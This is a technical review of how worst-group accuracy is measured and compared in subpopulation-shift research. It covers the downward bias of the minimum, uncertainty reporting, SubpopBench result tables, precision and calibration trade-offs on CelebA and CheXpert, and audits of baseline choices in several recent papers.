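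The worst group may not have been blond men in every run. One more correct answer among them raises the group's accuracy by 0.6 points, so a ± of 0.1 is hard to get from that group alone. In at least one run, the lowest accuracy probably came from a larger group, such as women who aren't blond. If so, the accuracy on blond men was somewhat higher than 90.4 per cent, but just as uncertain.

The ± may also leave out part of the variation in training. If DFR's three runs all started from the same ERM network, their spread reflects only the refitting of the final layer. This would be consistent with SubpopBench's results, where all three methods that retrain the final layer have small ± values.

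### Why the minimum is biased

Each group's measured accuracy $\hat a_g$ is right on average, but the lowest of them is too low on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_g \hat a_g\Big]\le\min_g a_g.$$

Measured worst-group accuracy (WGA) is biased downwards, because the measured minimum cannot exceed the measured score of the group that is truly worst, and it falls below that score whenever another group does worse by chance. The bias is small when one group is far behind the rest, as is usual for ERM on Waterbirds, and grows as a method brings the groups closer together. If all four Waterbirds groups had a true accuracy of 90 per cent, the expected WGA would be about one point lower. WGA therefore slightly understates the benefit of methods that equalise the groups.

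The bias is large when there are many small groups. NICO++ has 360 groups, with 50 test images planned for each. If a model has a true accuracy of 85 per cent on every group, the number of correct answers in a group follows a binomial distribution, and the group's score has a standard deviation of five percentage points. The lowest of 360 such scores is on average 69 per cent, so the model's measured WGA would be 16 points below its true accuracy even though it has no weak group.

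The real test set is probably noisier, because some groups are smaller than planned. With 360 full groups of 50, it would have 18,000 images, but it has 17,483, so at least 11 groups must fall short. Some appear to be much smaller, judging by the scores. Without group labels, Reweighting scores 25.0 ± 0.0 on NICO++ and CRT scores 33.3 ± 0.0. Neither score is possible in a group of 50, where every accuracy is a multiple of 2 per cent. A group of 48 could produce both, but three separately trained networks would rarely tie on that many images. It is more likely that each network classified one image correctly out of four, or out of three.

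If so, the gap between 25.0 and 33.3 per cent may reflect the classification of a single photograph. This also weakens the evidence from Bell and colleagues that methods rank in opposite ways on Waterbirds and NICO++, since the NICO++ ranking may depend on a few images.

Other measures of inequality between groups have a related problem. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the usual measures exaggerate the differences, especially when some groups are small. For the variance between groups they give the exact bias:

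$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed variance}]=\text{true variance}+\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of groups and $\sigma_k$ the standard error for group $k$. The imaginary NICO++ model has a true variance of zero, but its measured group accuracies would have a standard deviation of about five points.

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new test sets, with replacement, from the existing one. The observed accuracies already contain sampling noise and each redraw adds more, so the resampled groups differ even more than the observed ones. Lum and colleagues found that ordinary bootstrap intervals often miss the true value. Their corrected estimator subtracts the noise from both the original sample and the redraws. On census income data, differences between groups were significant only under the uncorrected measure.

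A simpler way to correct WGA is to split the test set at random, find the worst group in one half and report that group's accuracy in the other. This removes the bias from picking a group that scored low by chance, and the imaginary model would then score 85 per cent on average. However, each half contains fewer examples, so the group that scores lowest in the first half may not be the true worst group.

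### How the minimum distorts a gain

When researchers report the best of several methods, they select twice, taking the lowest score among the groups and the highest among the methods. Marchenko and Somov measured the effect of this double selection for language model prompts, but their approach also applies to training methods.

They first estimated how much the best prompt would gain by chance. They drew 4,000 bootstrap test sets, using the same examples for every prompt, and computed each prompt's gain in worst-group score over the original prompt. They then subtracted the gain each prompt had shown on the original test set, so that no prompt had a real advantage, and recorded the largest remaining gain in each draw. On CivilComments, the best of 36 prompts had gained 1.9 points, less than the average best gain of 2.7 points expected by chance.

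On all three datasets tested, the best prompt's gain from chance was about three times as large under worst-group accuracy as under balanced accuracy over the whole test set. The number of groups also matters. Dividing the same MultiNLI examples into ten random groups reduced the number of significant gains from 17 to none, even though the predictions were the same.

Worst-group accuracy can also understate a real gain. In a test of toxicity detection in six languages, one prompt significantly raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language at the start, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant. The gain in worst-group accuracy cannot exceed the gain on the group that was worst at the start, and the two are equal only if that group is still the worst. Reporting both gains therefore shows whether the worst group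 has changed.

Another approach is to do without fixed groups. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2021), in *Evaluating model performance under worst-case subpopulations*, consider every subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the data and is defined by chosen attributes $Z$, such as age and race. They look for the highest average loss over all of these:

$$W_\alpha=\inf_\eta\left\{\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\mu(Z)-\eta)_+\big]+\eta\right\}.$$

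Here $\mu(Z)$ is the expected loss for someone with attributes $Z$, and the subscript plus means that negative values count as zero. The best $\eta$ is the expected loss that only a share $\alpha$ of the data exceeds, so $W_\alpha$ is the average of $\mu(Z)$ over the worst share $\alpha$. To estimate $W_\alpha$, Li and colleagues fit a model of the loss on one part of the data, average its highest predictions on the other part, then swap the parts and repeat.

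This prevents a group of three photographs from determining the score, and it can reveal failures in combinations of attributes that nobody had defined as a group. But the proven bound on the error still grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so very rare groups remain hard to assess. The result is an average loss that depends on how well the second model predicts, and it can't be compared with published WGA scores.

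### Search luck and the repeated SubpopBench results

The standard deviation over seeds doesn't include the variation that comes from which configurations the search happens to try, which can be larger. In the 2021 study by Idrissi and colleagues, ERM's best configuration on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of 1.0 point over seeds, but the five best of the 50 configurations ranged from 79.4 to 85.6 per cent. A search that missed the top few would have given a lower score with an equally small standard deviation.

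SubpopBench allows a rough check because Yang and colleagues report some combinations twice, in the main results and in the comparison of backbones. The table lists both WGA scores for the setting without group labels, main result first. The network is the standard ResNet-50, or BERT for CivilComments.

| Dataset | ERM | JTT | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 69.1 and 67.0 | 71.2 and 74.3 | 89.0 and 89.6 |
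| CheXpert | 41.7 and 59.2 | 60.4 and 61.7 | 75.8 and 75.4 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 and 40.0 | 30.6 and 30.0 | 38.0 and 33.3 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 and 65.6 | 51.0 and 69.6 | 64.4 and 62.4 |

Half of the twelve pairs of scores differ by less than 2.3 points, but JTT's scores on CivilComments differ by 18.6 points and ERM's on CheXpert by 17.5. The JTT difference reverses its ranking against ERM on CivilComments, where JTT is 12.2 points behind in the main results and 4.0 points ahead in the backbone comparison.

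Yang and colleagues don't explain the differences. The backbone scores are reported without a ±, and many are identical with and without group labels, including ERM's 59.2 on CheXpert. Perhaps they are single runs chosen from one pool, while the main results are means of three new runs. Chance could then account for much of the gap. If the ± of 4.2 on JTT's main result is a standard error, its runs have a standard deviation of about 9 points, and a difference of 18.6 points between a single run and the mean of three others would not be very surprising (p = 0.2). Another possible cause is a new hyperparameter search that selected different values. The saved configurations and seeds of both experiments would show which explanation is right.

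### A procedure for reporting uncertainty

A researcher who compares a new method with ERM can cover most of these errors as follows.

1. **Run at least ten seeds per method.** If both methods have a standard deviation of 2 points, detecting a true difference of 5 points with 80 per cent probability takes about four runs each. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes about 17. If either method varies much more, as JTT did on CelebA, the number rises steeply.

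2. **State what the ± means.** The report should say whether it is a standard deviation or a standard error, how many runs it covers, and what changed between them. *When Masking Helps or Hurts Robustness in Compressed CLIP* (2026) does this well. It warns that its ± for Waterbirds includes the effect of drawing different test images, while its ± for CelebA and UrbanCars covers only the randomness of one processing step.

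3. **Pair the runs.** Both methods should use the same seeds, so that the researcher can compute one difference per seed and a t-interval over the differences. *GRIT* (2025), which proposes a method that learns from matched pairs of examples, does this with ten seeds. It reports a lead of 1.3 points over a related method, with an interval from −0.5 to 3.0, and notes that the interval covers variation in training but not in the test examples.

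4. **Compare predictions on the same examples.** Suppose one model classifies 150 of 180 blond men correctly and another 160. Treated as independent samples, the two scores are not significantly different (p = 0.13). But if the second model is right on 12 men whom the first gets wrong, and wrong on only two whom the first gets right, a paired test gives p = 0.01. This requires saving every prediction, which costs almost nothing.

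5. **Bootstrap over seeds and test examples together.** In each of several thousand rounds, draw seeds with replacement, then draw examples with replacement within each group, using the same draws for both methods. Compute each method's WGA and the difference between them. The middle 95 per cent of the differences gives an approximate interval. With three seeds there are only ten possible selections, which is another reason to run more. With many small groups, the bias that Lum and colleagues describe makes the interval unreliable, and the split test set is safer.

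6. **Report the change on ERM's worst group as well as the change in WGA.** Both need the number of test examples in the group. The researcher should also say whether the WGA is the mean of each run's minimum or the minimum of the mean group accuracies. If two groups score 60 and 80 per cent in one run and 80 and 60 in the next, the first definition gives 60 and the second 70. The first is the better guide for someone who will train and use a single model.

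7. **Allow for selection.** If the paper highlights the best of several variants, the researcher should compare its gain with the best gain expected by chance, as Marchenko and Somov do. Repeating both hyperparameter searches, where computing time permits, would cover search luck too.

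## Reading the results across datasets and metrics

In SubpopBench's main table, which covers the setting without group labels, ERM averages 59.9 per cent WGA over the 12 datasets, GroupDRO 64.5, CRT 66.1 and DFR 66.2. Of the other 13 methods in this 2023 comparison, the best is a variant of CRT at 65.4 and the worst is LfF, which trains a biased and a debiased network side by side, at 52.9. Four methods average less than ERM. (We calculated the sums, differences and reconstructed counts below for this reference.)

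| Dataset | ERM | GroupDRO | CRT | DFR | DFR minus ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 41.7 | 74.7 | 74.6 | 75.8 | +34.1 |
| Waterbirds | 69.1 | 73.1 | 76.3 | 89.0 | +19.9 |
| CelebA | 57.6 | 68.3 | 69.6 | 73.7 | +16.1 |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 60.8 | +10.7 |
| NICO++ | 35.0 | 31.1 | 33.3 | 38.0 | +3.0 |
| CivilComments | 63.2 | 61.5 | 67.8 | 64.4 | +1.2 |
| MIMICNotes | 80.4 | 83.7 | 83.4 | 80.2 | −0.2 |
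| MetaShift | 82.1 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 81.4 | −0.7 |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 31.1 | 31.1 | 26.3 | −1.4 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 68.6 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 67.1 | −1.5 |
| ImageNetBG | 76.8 | 76.4 | 78.2 | 74.4 | −2.4 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.1 | 65.4 | 63.8 | −2.6 |

DFR gains a total of 80.8 points over ERM on the first four datasets and loses a net 4.6 points on the other eight. CheXpert accounts for 45 per cent of DFR's net gain and 60 per cent of GroupDRO's. Without CheXpert, the average gain over ERM falls to 3.8 points for DFR, 3.7 for CRT and 2.0 for GroupDRO.

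DFR's first place depends on Waterbirds, where its retraining data are already balanced between backgrounds. On the other 11 datasets CRT is ahead by about one point on average. It also beats ERM on nine of the 12 datasets, while DFR does so on six.

### Three columns that are not worst-group accuracy

The columns for MIMICNotes, CXRMultisite and Living17 disagree with the detailed tables that Yang and colleagues give for each dataset:

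| Dataset | ERM, main table | ERM, detailed table | DFR, main table | DFR, detailed table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMICNotes | 80.4 | 24.2 | 80.2 | 67.3 |
| CXRMultisite | 50.1 | 0.0 | 60.8 | 0.6 |
| Living17 | 27.7 | 5.7 | 26.3 | 6.0 |

The detailed figures are the credible ones. Worst-group accuracy (WGA) cannot exceed balanced accuracy, which is 62.4 per cent for ERM on MIMICNotes, so ERM's WGA there cannot be 80.4 per cent. The Living17 column contains average accuracies. ERM's true WGA on Living17 is 5.7 per cent, about what random guessing among 17 classes would give. It is unclear what the other two columns measure.

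With the detailed figures, the averages become 49.2 for ERM, 55.7 for GroupDRO, 58.1 for CRT and 58.5 for DFR. The order stays the same, but the gains come from different datasets. DFR now gains 43.1 points on MIMICNotes and almost nothing on CXRMultisite.

On CXRMultisite, the hospital matches the diagnosis for 90 per cent of each class. A model that predicted the diagnosis from the hospital alone would have an average accuracy of 90 per cent, a balanced accuracy of 90, an adjusted accuracy of 50 and a WGA of zero. DFR's scores are close to these, at 89.7, 90.4, 50.4 and 0.6. ERM has an average accuracy of 98.3 per cent and a balanced accuracy of 50.0 because it never predicts pneumonia. Balancing the classes thus replaced ERM's model with one that, in effect, recognises the hospital.

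### Gains by type of shift

Yang and colleagues assign each dataset to its dominant type of shift. They find consistent gains over ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, little gain under attribute imbalance, and none under attribute generalisation. Half of the datasets mix several types of shift, so the six that contain only one are a cleaner test. The next table uses the detailed figures to compare ERM with the highest-scoring other method. Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates the gains somewhat.

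| Dataset | Type of shift | ERM, no labels | Best other method | ERM, all labels | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaShift | Spurious correlation | 82.1 | 85.1 | 82.6 | 85.9 |
| MIMICNotes | Class imbalance | 24.2 | 73.1 | 18.7 | 73.1 |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4 | 66.8 | 66.8 | 76.0 |
| MIMIC-CXR | Attribute imbalance | 68.6 | 68.7 | 68.9 | 74.4 |
| ImageNetBG | Attribute generalisation | 76.8 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 82.4 |
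| Living17 | Attribute generalisation | 5.7 | 9.3 | 8.7 | 11.3 |

The result for class imbalance is clear. The evidence on spurious correlations is less conclusive than it looks, because the large gains come from Waterbirds and CelebA, which also have class imbalance. MetaShift has a spurious correlation without class imbalance, but the correlation is weak and ERM already does well there.

The pessimistic finding on attribute imbalance holds only without group labels. In that setting most of the methods balance classes, which changes almost nothing on MultiNLI and MIMIC-CXR because their classes are already nearly equal. Existing methods can help when group labels are available. GroupDRO then beats ERM by 9.2 points on MultiNLI and 5.5 on MIMIC-CXR. Those scores come from oracle selection, but Idrissi and colleagues found a similar lead on MultiNLI when selecting on validation data.

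Attribute generalisation differs from the other types of shift because no method can give more weight to a group that is absent from the training data. The datasets that test it, ImageNetBG and Living17, also have no attribute labels in any setting.

### Whether the features or the classifier needs balancing

The three methods that retrain only the final layer have the three highest averages in the main table. To find out why, Yang and colleagues split each network into a feature extractor and a classifier, the final layer. They trained each part in three ways: by ordinary ERM, by balanced sampling, and by reweighting. They then averaged the WGA over the datasets with each type of shift. The table shows the change in points relative to ERM:

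| Type of shift | Classifier balanced | Features balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Class imbalance | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Spurious correlation | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Under spurious correlation and class imbalance, the whole benefit comes from balancing the classifier. Under attribute imbalance, only balanced features help. Yang and colleagues conclude that ERM's features are good enough for only some shifts.

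They present this as a challenge to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022), which found that GroupDRO's gains come largely from weighting the learned features better in the final layer, and hardly from learning better features. But that paper was about spurious correlations, where the two studies agree. It also found that a network's WGA after DFR rises linearly with its accuracy on data like the training data. On natural datasets, a network that generalises well has usually learned the core features too.

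The evidence that ERM's features fail under attribute imbalance is weak. A gain of 1.1 points is small compared with the ±2.3 on ERM's MultiNLI score alone. If the experiment balanced classes, as the main results without group labels do, it left the attributes unbalanced and can't show how much training features on balanced groups would help.

Failure under attribute generalisation may come from a lack of suitable data for training the classifier, rather than from the features. Kirichenko and colleagues cite work on domain generalisation in which ERM's features gave strong results once the final layer was trained on data from the new domain.

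*Freeze then Train* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that ERM learns the core features only if their noise, the part of the label that they cannot predict, is much smaller than that of the spurious features. In its experiments, ERM training improved accuracy after last-layer retraining when the core features were less noisy than the spurious ones and lowered it when they were noisier. The paper proposes extracting some features without class labels, for example by contrastive learning, and freezing them before ordinary training.

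On Waterbirds the bird almost always determines the label, so the condition holds. It may not hold for X-rays where the disease is faint and the hospital is easy to recognise. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on medical data and found that it can raise WGA but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. I therefore think ERM's features are sufficient on the standard image benchmarks, but whether they are sufficient in medicine is still an open question.

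### What a higher worst-group accuracy costs on CelebA

WGA does not measure precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. With all group labels on CelebA, the two move in opposite directions:

| Metric | ERM | GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | 62.6 | 89.0 |
| Average accuracy | 95.1 | 91.4 |
| Lowest precision of either class | 76.4 | 61.5 |
| Calibration error | 3.3 | 8.0 |
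| Balanced accuracy | 93.4 | 93.3 |
| AUROC | 98.4 | 98.1 |

The published accuracy, precision and F1-score are enough to reconstruct what happens to 1,000 typical test faces, of which about 133 are blond:

| | ERM: labelled blond | ERM: labelled not blond | GroupDRO: labelled blond | GroupDRO: labelled not blond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond (133) | 121 | 12 | 127 | 6 |
| Not blond (867) | 37 | 830 | 80 | 787 |

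GroupDRO correctly labels six more people as blond, but it also wrongly labels 43 more as blond. Precision for the blond class falls from 77% (121 of 158) to 61% (127 of 207). Only about nine of the 1,000 faces are blond men, so the 26.4-point rise in worst-group accuracy amounts to classifying two or three more of them correctly.

Yang and colleagues found that, across many models on representative datasets, those with higher WGA tended to have lower worst-class precision and higher calibration error, which they call a fundamental trade-off. Adjusted and balanced accuracy rose with WGA, while other metrics showed no consistent relation to it. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* confirms the link between adjusted accuracy and WGA, and also reports smaller gaps between the best and worst groups where adjusted accuracy is higher.

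### Whether the trade-off is inherent

On Waterbirds with all group labels, ERM has the lowest WGA and the lowest precision of any method. LISA improves on ERM in both, raising WGA from 69.1 to 88.7 per cent and worst-class precision from 60.7 to 79.5, and it cuts calibration error from 12.9 to 5.4. Relying on the background causes errors in both classes, so reducing that reliance can improve both WGA and precision.

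On CelebA, the nearly constant AUROC suggests another mechanism. AUROC doesn't depend on the decision threshold between blond and not blond. GroupDRO ranks the faces about as well as ERM but labels more of them blond, much as ERM would with a lower threshold.

Balanced softmax allows a rough check because it corrects the training loss for class sizes but uses no group labels in training. On CelebA it reaches 83.3 per cent WGA, with an average accuracy of 91.9 and a precision of 62.9. DFR has the same average accuracy and a precision of 63.2, but a WGA of 90.4. Correcting for class size therefore adds about 21 points of WGA over ERM, and using the groups adds about seven more at almost the same precision. A direct test, which the published tables don't include, would vary the threshold of the saved ERM model and record WGA and precision at each setting.

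Class proportions determine how much precision suffers. If a share $\pi$ of the examples belongs to the rare class, and the model classifies a share $r$ of that class and a share $s$ of the other class correctly, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi r}{\pi r+(1-\pi)(1-s)}.$$

If the classes were equally common, the two CelebA models above would have precisions of about 95 and 91 per cent instead of 76 and 61. The formula also gives the lowest precision possible at a given WGA if $r$ and $s$ are both set to the WGA, because neither can be below the accuracy of the worst group. With two equally common classes, precision is at least as high as WGA. When one class makes up 10 per cent of the data, a WGA of 75 per cent guarantees a precision of only 25 per cent for that class, and guaranteeing 90 per cent precision requires a WGA of 98.8 per cent.

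Reweighting also distorts the predicted probabilities. If a model trained with equal class weights gives a face a 50 per cent chance of being blond, but only a fraction $\pi$ = 13.3 per cent of people are blond, the correct probability is 13.3 per cent, because correcting for the weights multiplies the odds by $\pi/(1-\pi)$. This correction doesn't change the ranking, and a user who wants to keep the extra faces that reweighting classifies as blond can lower the threshold from 50 to 13.3 per cent. If the weights vary by group, one correction per class is only approximate.

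*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) separates the effects of training and thresholds in a related problem, where the model outputs a set of possible labels and coverage is the share of sets that contain the true one. With a separate threshold for each group, worst-group coverage depended much less on the training method. Separate thresholds lowered worst-group coverage in seven of 34 combinations of setting and method, by at most 0.014. Training still affected how informative the sets were, and the most accurate method gave the smallest worst-group sets in four of eight settings. High coverage alone is weak evidence that a method is useful, because a set that contains every label always includes the true one. On CelebA, a third way of setting thresholds, designed to withstand shifts, often produced sets that contained both labels.

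### Choosing metrics for a chest X-ray model

CheXpert shows why the choice of metric matters in practice. The class that Yang and colleagues predict there is "no finding", meaning an X-ray without any sign of disease, and only about one X-ray in ten belongs to it. These are the results without group labels, with approximate counts in the last two rows:

| | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | 41.7 | 75.8 |
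| AUROC | 85.4 | 86.0 |
| Precision of "no finding" | 42.3 | 28.6 |
| Calibration error | 5.0 | 25.6 |
| Normal X-rays correctly cleared, per 1,000 | 45 | 76 |
| X-rays with a finding wrongly cleared, per 1,000 | 63 | 189 |

DFR has a far higher WGA than ERM. But if a hospital sent patients home whenever the model found nothing on their X-ray, using DFR instead of ERM would triple the number of missed findings. DFR's sensitivity, the share of X-rays with a finding that it recognises, is 79 per cent, compared with 93 per cent for ERM. Neither model would be acceptable for this purpose at these thresholds. WGA does not reflect this difference because it counts a missed disease and a false alarm as equally bad.

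The metrics to report depend on what the hospital does with the output:

| Use | Metrics to report beside WGA |
|---|---|
| Clearing normal X-rays without a radiologist | Sensitivity in every patient group, and the share of cleared X-rays that have a finding |
| Flagging X-rays for a second look | Sensitivity at the number of flags that staff can handle, and the precision of the flags |
| Sorting the radiologists' queue | AUROC in each patient group and each hospital |
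| Showing doctors a probability | Calibration error in each patient group |

Breaking results down by group and hospital is essential because aggregate metrics can miss poor performance. ERM's AUROC on CXRMultisite is 93.1 per cent, but ranking patients by hospital alone would give 90 per cent. SubpopBench's worst-case precision is the lowest precision across classes, not groups, so it can miss low precision for Black women, for example.

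To compare two methods for clearing X-rays, a researcher should set each model's threshold on validation data so that both reach the same sensitivity, perhaps 95 per cent in the worst patient group, and then compare how many normal X-rays each clears. If the probabilities are well calibrated, the researcher can instead base the threshold on how much worse it is to miss a finding than to raise a false alarm. If a miss is $k$ times as bad, the model should flag every X-ray whose probability of a finding exceeds $1/(1+k)$, which is 5 per cent for $k=19$. The researcher should also recalculate precision with the formula above, using the clinic's own share of patients with a finding.

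A model can score differently across patient groups without being at fault. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) works out the properties of the best possible predictor under different causal assumptions. If groups differ in their features, but the same features imply the same risk in each group, this predictor can be calibrated in every group and still have unequal error rates. If the outcome influences who enters the dataset, as when doctors mostly X-ray people they suspect are ill, a model calibrated on the dataset may be miscalibrated for the wider population. A report on a chest X-ray model should therefore state how patients were selected and how often findings occur in each group.

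## Checking a paper's claim of improvement

To judge the results table in a paper that proposes a new method, readers have to piece together the label setting, the tuning and the origin of each baseline score from captions, footnotes and appendices. (We calculated the averages, differences and standard errors below for this reference unless a source is named.)

### How four recent papers set up their comparisons

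*Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (To, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) replaces a network's final layer with an ensemble. *Group-Robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (Qiao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) learns a separate weight for each training example. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) retrains the final layer with weights that depend on the model's uncertainty. Garg and colleagues (2026) use a tree of "easy" and "hard" branches to infer groups from early mistakes. For photographs, all four papers use a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and the three that cover text use BERT for it.

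| | To and colleagues | Qiao and colleagues | Ye and colleagues | Garg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 9 of SubpopBench's 12 | Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI, CivilComments | The same four, CheXpert, CMNIST | Waterbirds, CelebA, CMNIST, ISIC, UMNIST |
| Group labels for fitting | None in one table, validation labels in another | Half the validation set | None | None |
| Selection score | Validation WGA | WGA on the other half | Worst-class accuracy | Pseudo-WGA |
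| Search | Number of settings not stated | Random draws from a grid, number not stated | Tuned on half the validation set | Automated search, same budget for rerun baselines |
| Seeds | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Baseline scores | Mostly copied, plus their own ERM and ensembles | Mostly equal to published scores, one method rerun | Several equal to published scores | Copied scores starred, missing ones rerun |

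Garg and colleagues are the most open about where their numbers come from. But the ERM scores they copied are weak, at 63.3 per cent on Waterbirds and 40.3 on CelebA, so their method leads by 24.7 and 45.8 points. Against the best-tuned ERM of 2021, the leads would be 2.5 and 6.4 points. That is still a good result, because the 2021 study used group labels for selection and Garg and colleagues did not. On UMNIST, where they reran several baselines, DFR scored 97.1 per cent and their method 93.7.

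### Diverse Prototypical Ensembles

Diverse Prototypical Ensembles (DPE) starts from a network trained by ERM, freezes its features and replaces the final layer with 15 small classifiers. Each classifier has one prototype per class, which is a point in the space of features, and favours the class whose prototype is nearest. If $f(x)$ is the feature vector of an image and $p_j^{k}$ the prototype of class $k$ in classifier $j$, the probability of class $k$ is

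$$P_j(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp\left(-D(f(x),p_j^{k})\right)}{\sum_i \exp\left(-D(f(x),p_j^{i})\right)}.$$

Here $D$ is a learned factor times the distance between the two vectors after scaling both to length one. DPE averages the probabilities from the 15 classifiers and predicts the class with the highest average.

To and colleagues train the classifiers one after another, each on a different random subset of the validation set, balanced by group if group labels are available and by class otherwise. They penalize the inner products between prototypes of the same class to push the prototypes apart, with the aim that some will represent unlabelled subpopulations. They also had ChatGPT describe the Waterbirds images nearest to each prototype, and it found themes such as pose and habitat, but they treat this result as exploratory.

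The paper uses the same splits, networks and number of seeds as SubpopBench, but leaves out the three datasets that contain MIMIC patient records. On the eight datasets other than Living17, its scores for ERM, CRT and DFR match SubpopBench's exactly. It differs from the benchmark in three ways that affect the comparison.

The first thing to check is how models were selected. To and colleagues say that they tune and select models by validation worst-group accuracy, and they make no exception for the table headed "without subgroup annotations". The SubpopBench scores in that table come from models selected by worst-class accuracy. DPE leads DFR on CelebA by 8.2 points in that table, with the same kind of ERM network. The lead is 1.4 points in their other table, where both methods are allowed to use validation group labels.

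Second, they add a stronger ERM baseline, ERM\*, with more data augmentation and longer training (300 epochs on Waterbirds). Average WGA over the eight datasets is 61.5 per cent for SubpopBench's ERM, 69.5 for ERM\*, 70.1 for DFR and 77.1 for DPE on top of ERM\*. About half of DPE's lead over the older ERM therefore comes from better ordinary training, and the researchers deserve credit for making this visible. More than half of ERM\*'s own gain comes from CheXpert, where WGA rises from 41.7 to 75.6 per cent while average accuracy falls from 88.6 to 79.4. That pattern resembles the effect of class balancing, which they don't mention using at this stage.

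The third is Living17. SubpopBench trains from scratch on this dataset because its photographs come from ImageNet, but To and colleagues report using a pretrained ResNet-50 for image data. Their average accuracy of 87 per cent, against 27.7 for ERM in SubpopBench, also suggests pretraining. If so, DPE's rise from 53.3 to 63.0 per cent WGA is not evidence of generalisation to unseen subclasses. The averages they quote for ERM and DFR, 57.7 and 65.2 per cent, can be reproduced only by using 27.7 and 26.3 for Living17. Those two values are SubpopBench's average accuracies, so the quoted averages mix two metrics and two kinds of backbone.

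### A results table assembled from several studies

The method of Qiao and colleagues, group-robust sample reweighting (GSR), sets aside a tenth of the training data and trains by ERM on the rest. It then retrains the final layer on the part set aside, with a weight for each example. To choose the weights, it estimates how a little more weight on example $z_i$ would change the loss of group $g$ in a separate set with group labels:

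$$I(z_i,g)=-\nabla R_g^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z_i).$$

The two gradients measure how the group's loss and the example's loss respond to changes in the final layer. $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the weighted training loss, accounts for its curvature. A negative value means that giving the example more weight should reduce the group's loss. GSR adjusts the weights accordingly, prioritizing groups with high loss, then retrains the layer and repeats.

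GSR averages 82.5 per cent worst-group accuracy over four datasets, one point more than DFR. The two methods score the same on Waterbirds. GSR is 1.3 points lower on CelebA, 3.8 points higher on MultiNLI and 1.6 points higher on CivilComments.

The baselines in this table were produced under different protocols. GroupDRO's scores on Waterbirds and CelebA equal those Sagawa and colleagues published in 2019 after trying eight settings. On all four datasets, the scores for group-balanced sampling equal those of Idrissi and colleagues, who searched over 50 settings. Qiao and colleagues reran only MAPLE, an earlier reweighting method, and say so in a footnote.

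Qiao and colleagues' row for SELF, which finetunes the final layer on examples where two models disagree, matches the results of LaBonte and colleagues. However, they list SELF as using no group labels, although the original experiments used them for model selection. They also state in the caption that every row uses five seeds, but SELF's results used three. They leave SELF's CivilComments score blank and describe it as missing from the original paper, which reports 79.1 per cent. They were still right to omit that score, because it is for a version of the dataset with four groups and they use 16.

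Even the ± values differ in meaning. The caption describes them as standard deviations over seeds. For GroupDRO they are 1.1 on Waterbirds, 2.3 on CelebA and 1.4 on MultiNLI. These equal the standard errors of a single score on the smallest test groups, which have 642, 180 and 886 examples respectively, so they probably reflect test group size instead of variation between runs.

GSR still has an advantage. LaBonte and colleagues list two other sets of DFR scores, one from earlier papers and one from their own implementation. On the three datasets other than CivilComments, DFR averages 85.3, 84.4 or 83.4 per cent depending on the version, and GSR averages 86.1, a lead of 0.8 to 2.7 points. The most informative comparison is with a version of GSR that leaves out $H$, because Qiao and colleagues ran both themselves. That version averages 79.4 per cent, so the curvature term adds about three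 points.

### When the baseline changes from paper to paper

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* gives the source of its copied scores, so readers can easily check its choice of baseline. On Waterbirds, it reports 91.2 per cent for its new method and 78.6 per cent for GroupDRO, a score taken from SubpopBench. The new method therefore leads by 12.6 points, but it would trail by 0.2 points against the 91.4 per cent that Qiao and colleagues list for GroupDRO. The difference matters because the new method adds a penalty to a worst-group loss like GroupDRO's, so comparing the two helps show what the penalty contributes.

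The same can happen within a single table. To and colleagues list two versions of DFR on MultiNLI, at 63.8 and 74.7 per cent. DPE beats the first by 11.0 points when it uses the older ERM network, and the second by 0.6 points when it uses the stronger one.

Ye and colleagues appear to mix versions of both a method and a dataset. Their DFR scores for text match those from LaBonte and colleagues' implementation, but their DFR scores for images don't. Their CivilComments column lists both DFR, at 81.8 per cent, and JTT, at 69.3 per cent, although LaBonte and colleagues had left JTT out of their own column because its score was for the version of the dataset with more groups.

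Ye and colleagues omit a fairer baseline from their table, class-balanced retraining of the final layer, which, like their method, uses no group labels. It scored 92.6 per cent on Waterbirds and 80.4 on CivilComments, against 92.2 and 80.2 for their method. On CelebA and MultiNLI, where balancing the classes doesn't balance the groups, their method leads by 10.7 and 9.8 points. Their claim of improvement is therefore well supported only on those two datasets.

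### An audit of one gain on Waterbirds

To and colleagues report 94.1 per cent worst-group accuracy for DPE on Waterbirds without subgroup annotations. The lowest score in the same column is 69.1, for SubpopBench's ERM, so DPE's largest gain over any method in that column is 25.0 points.

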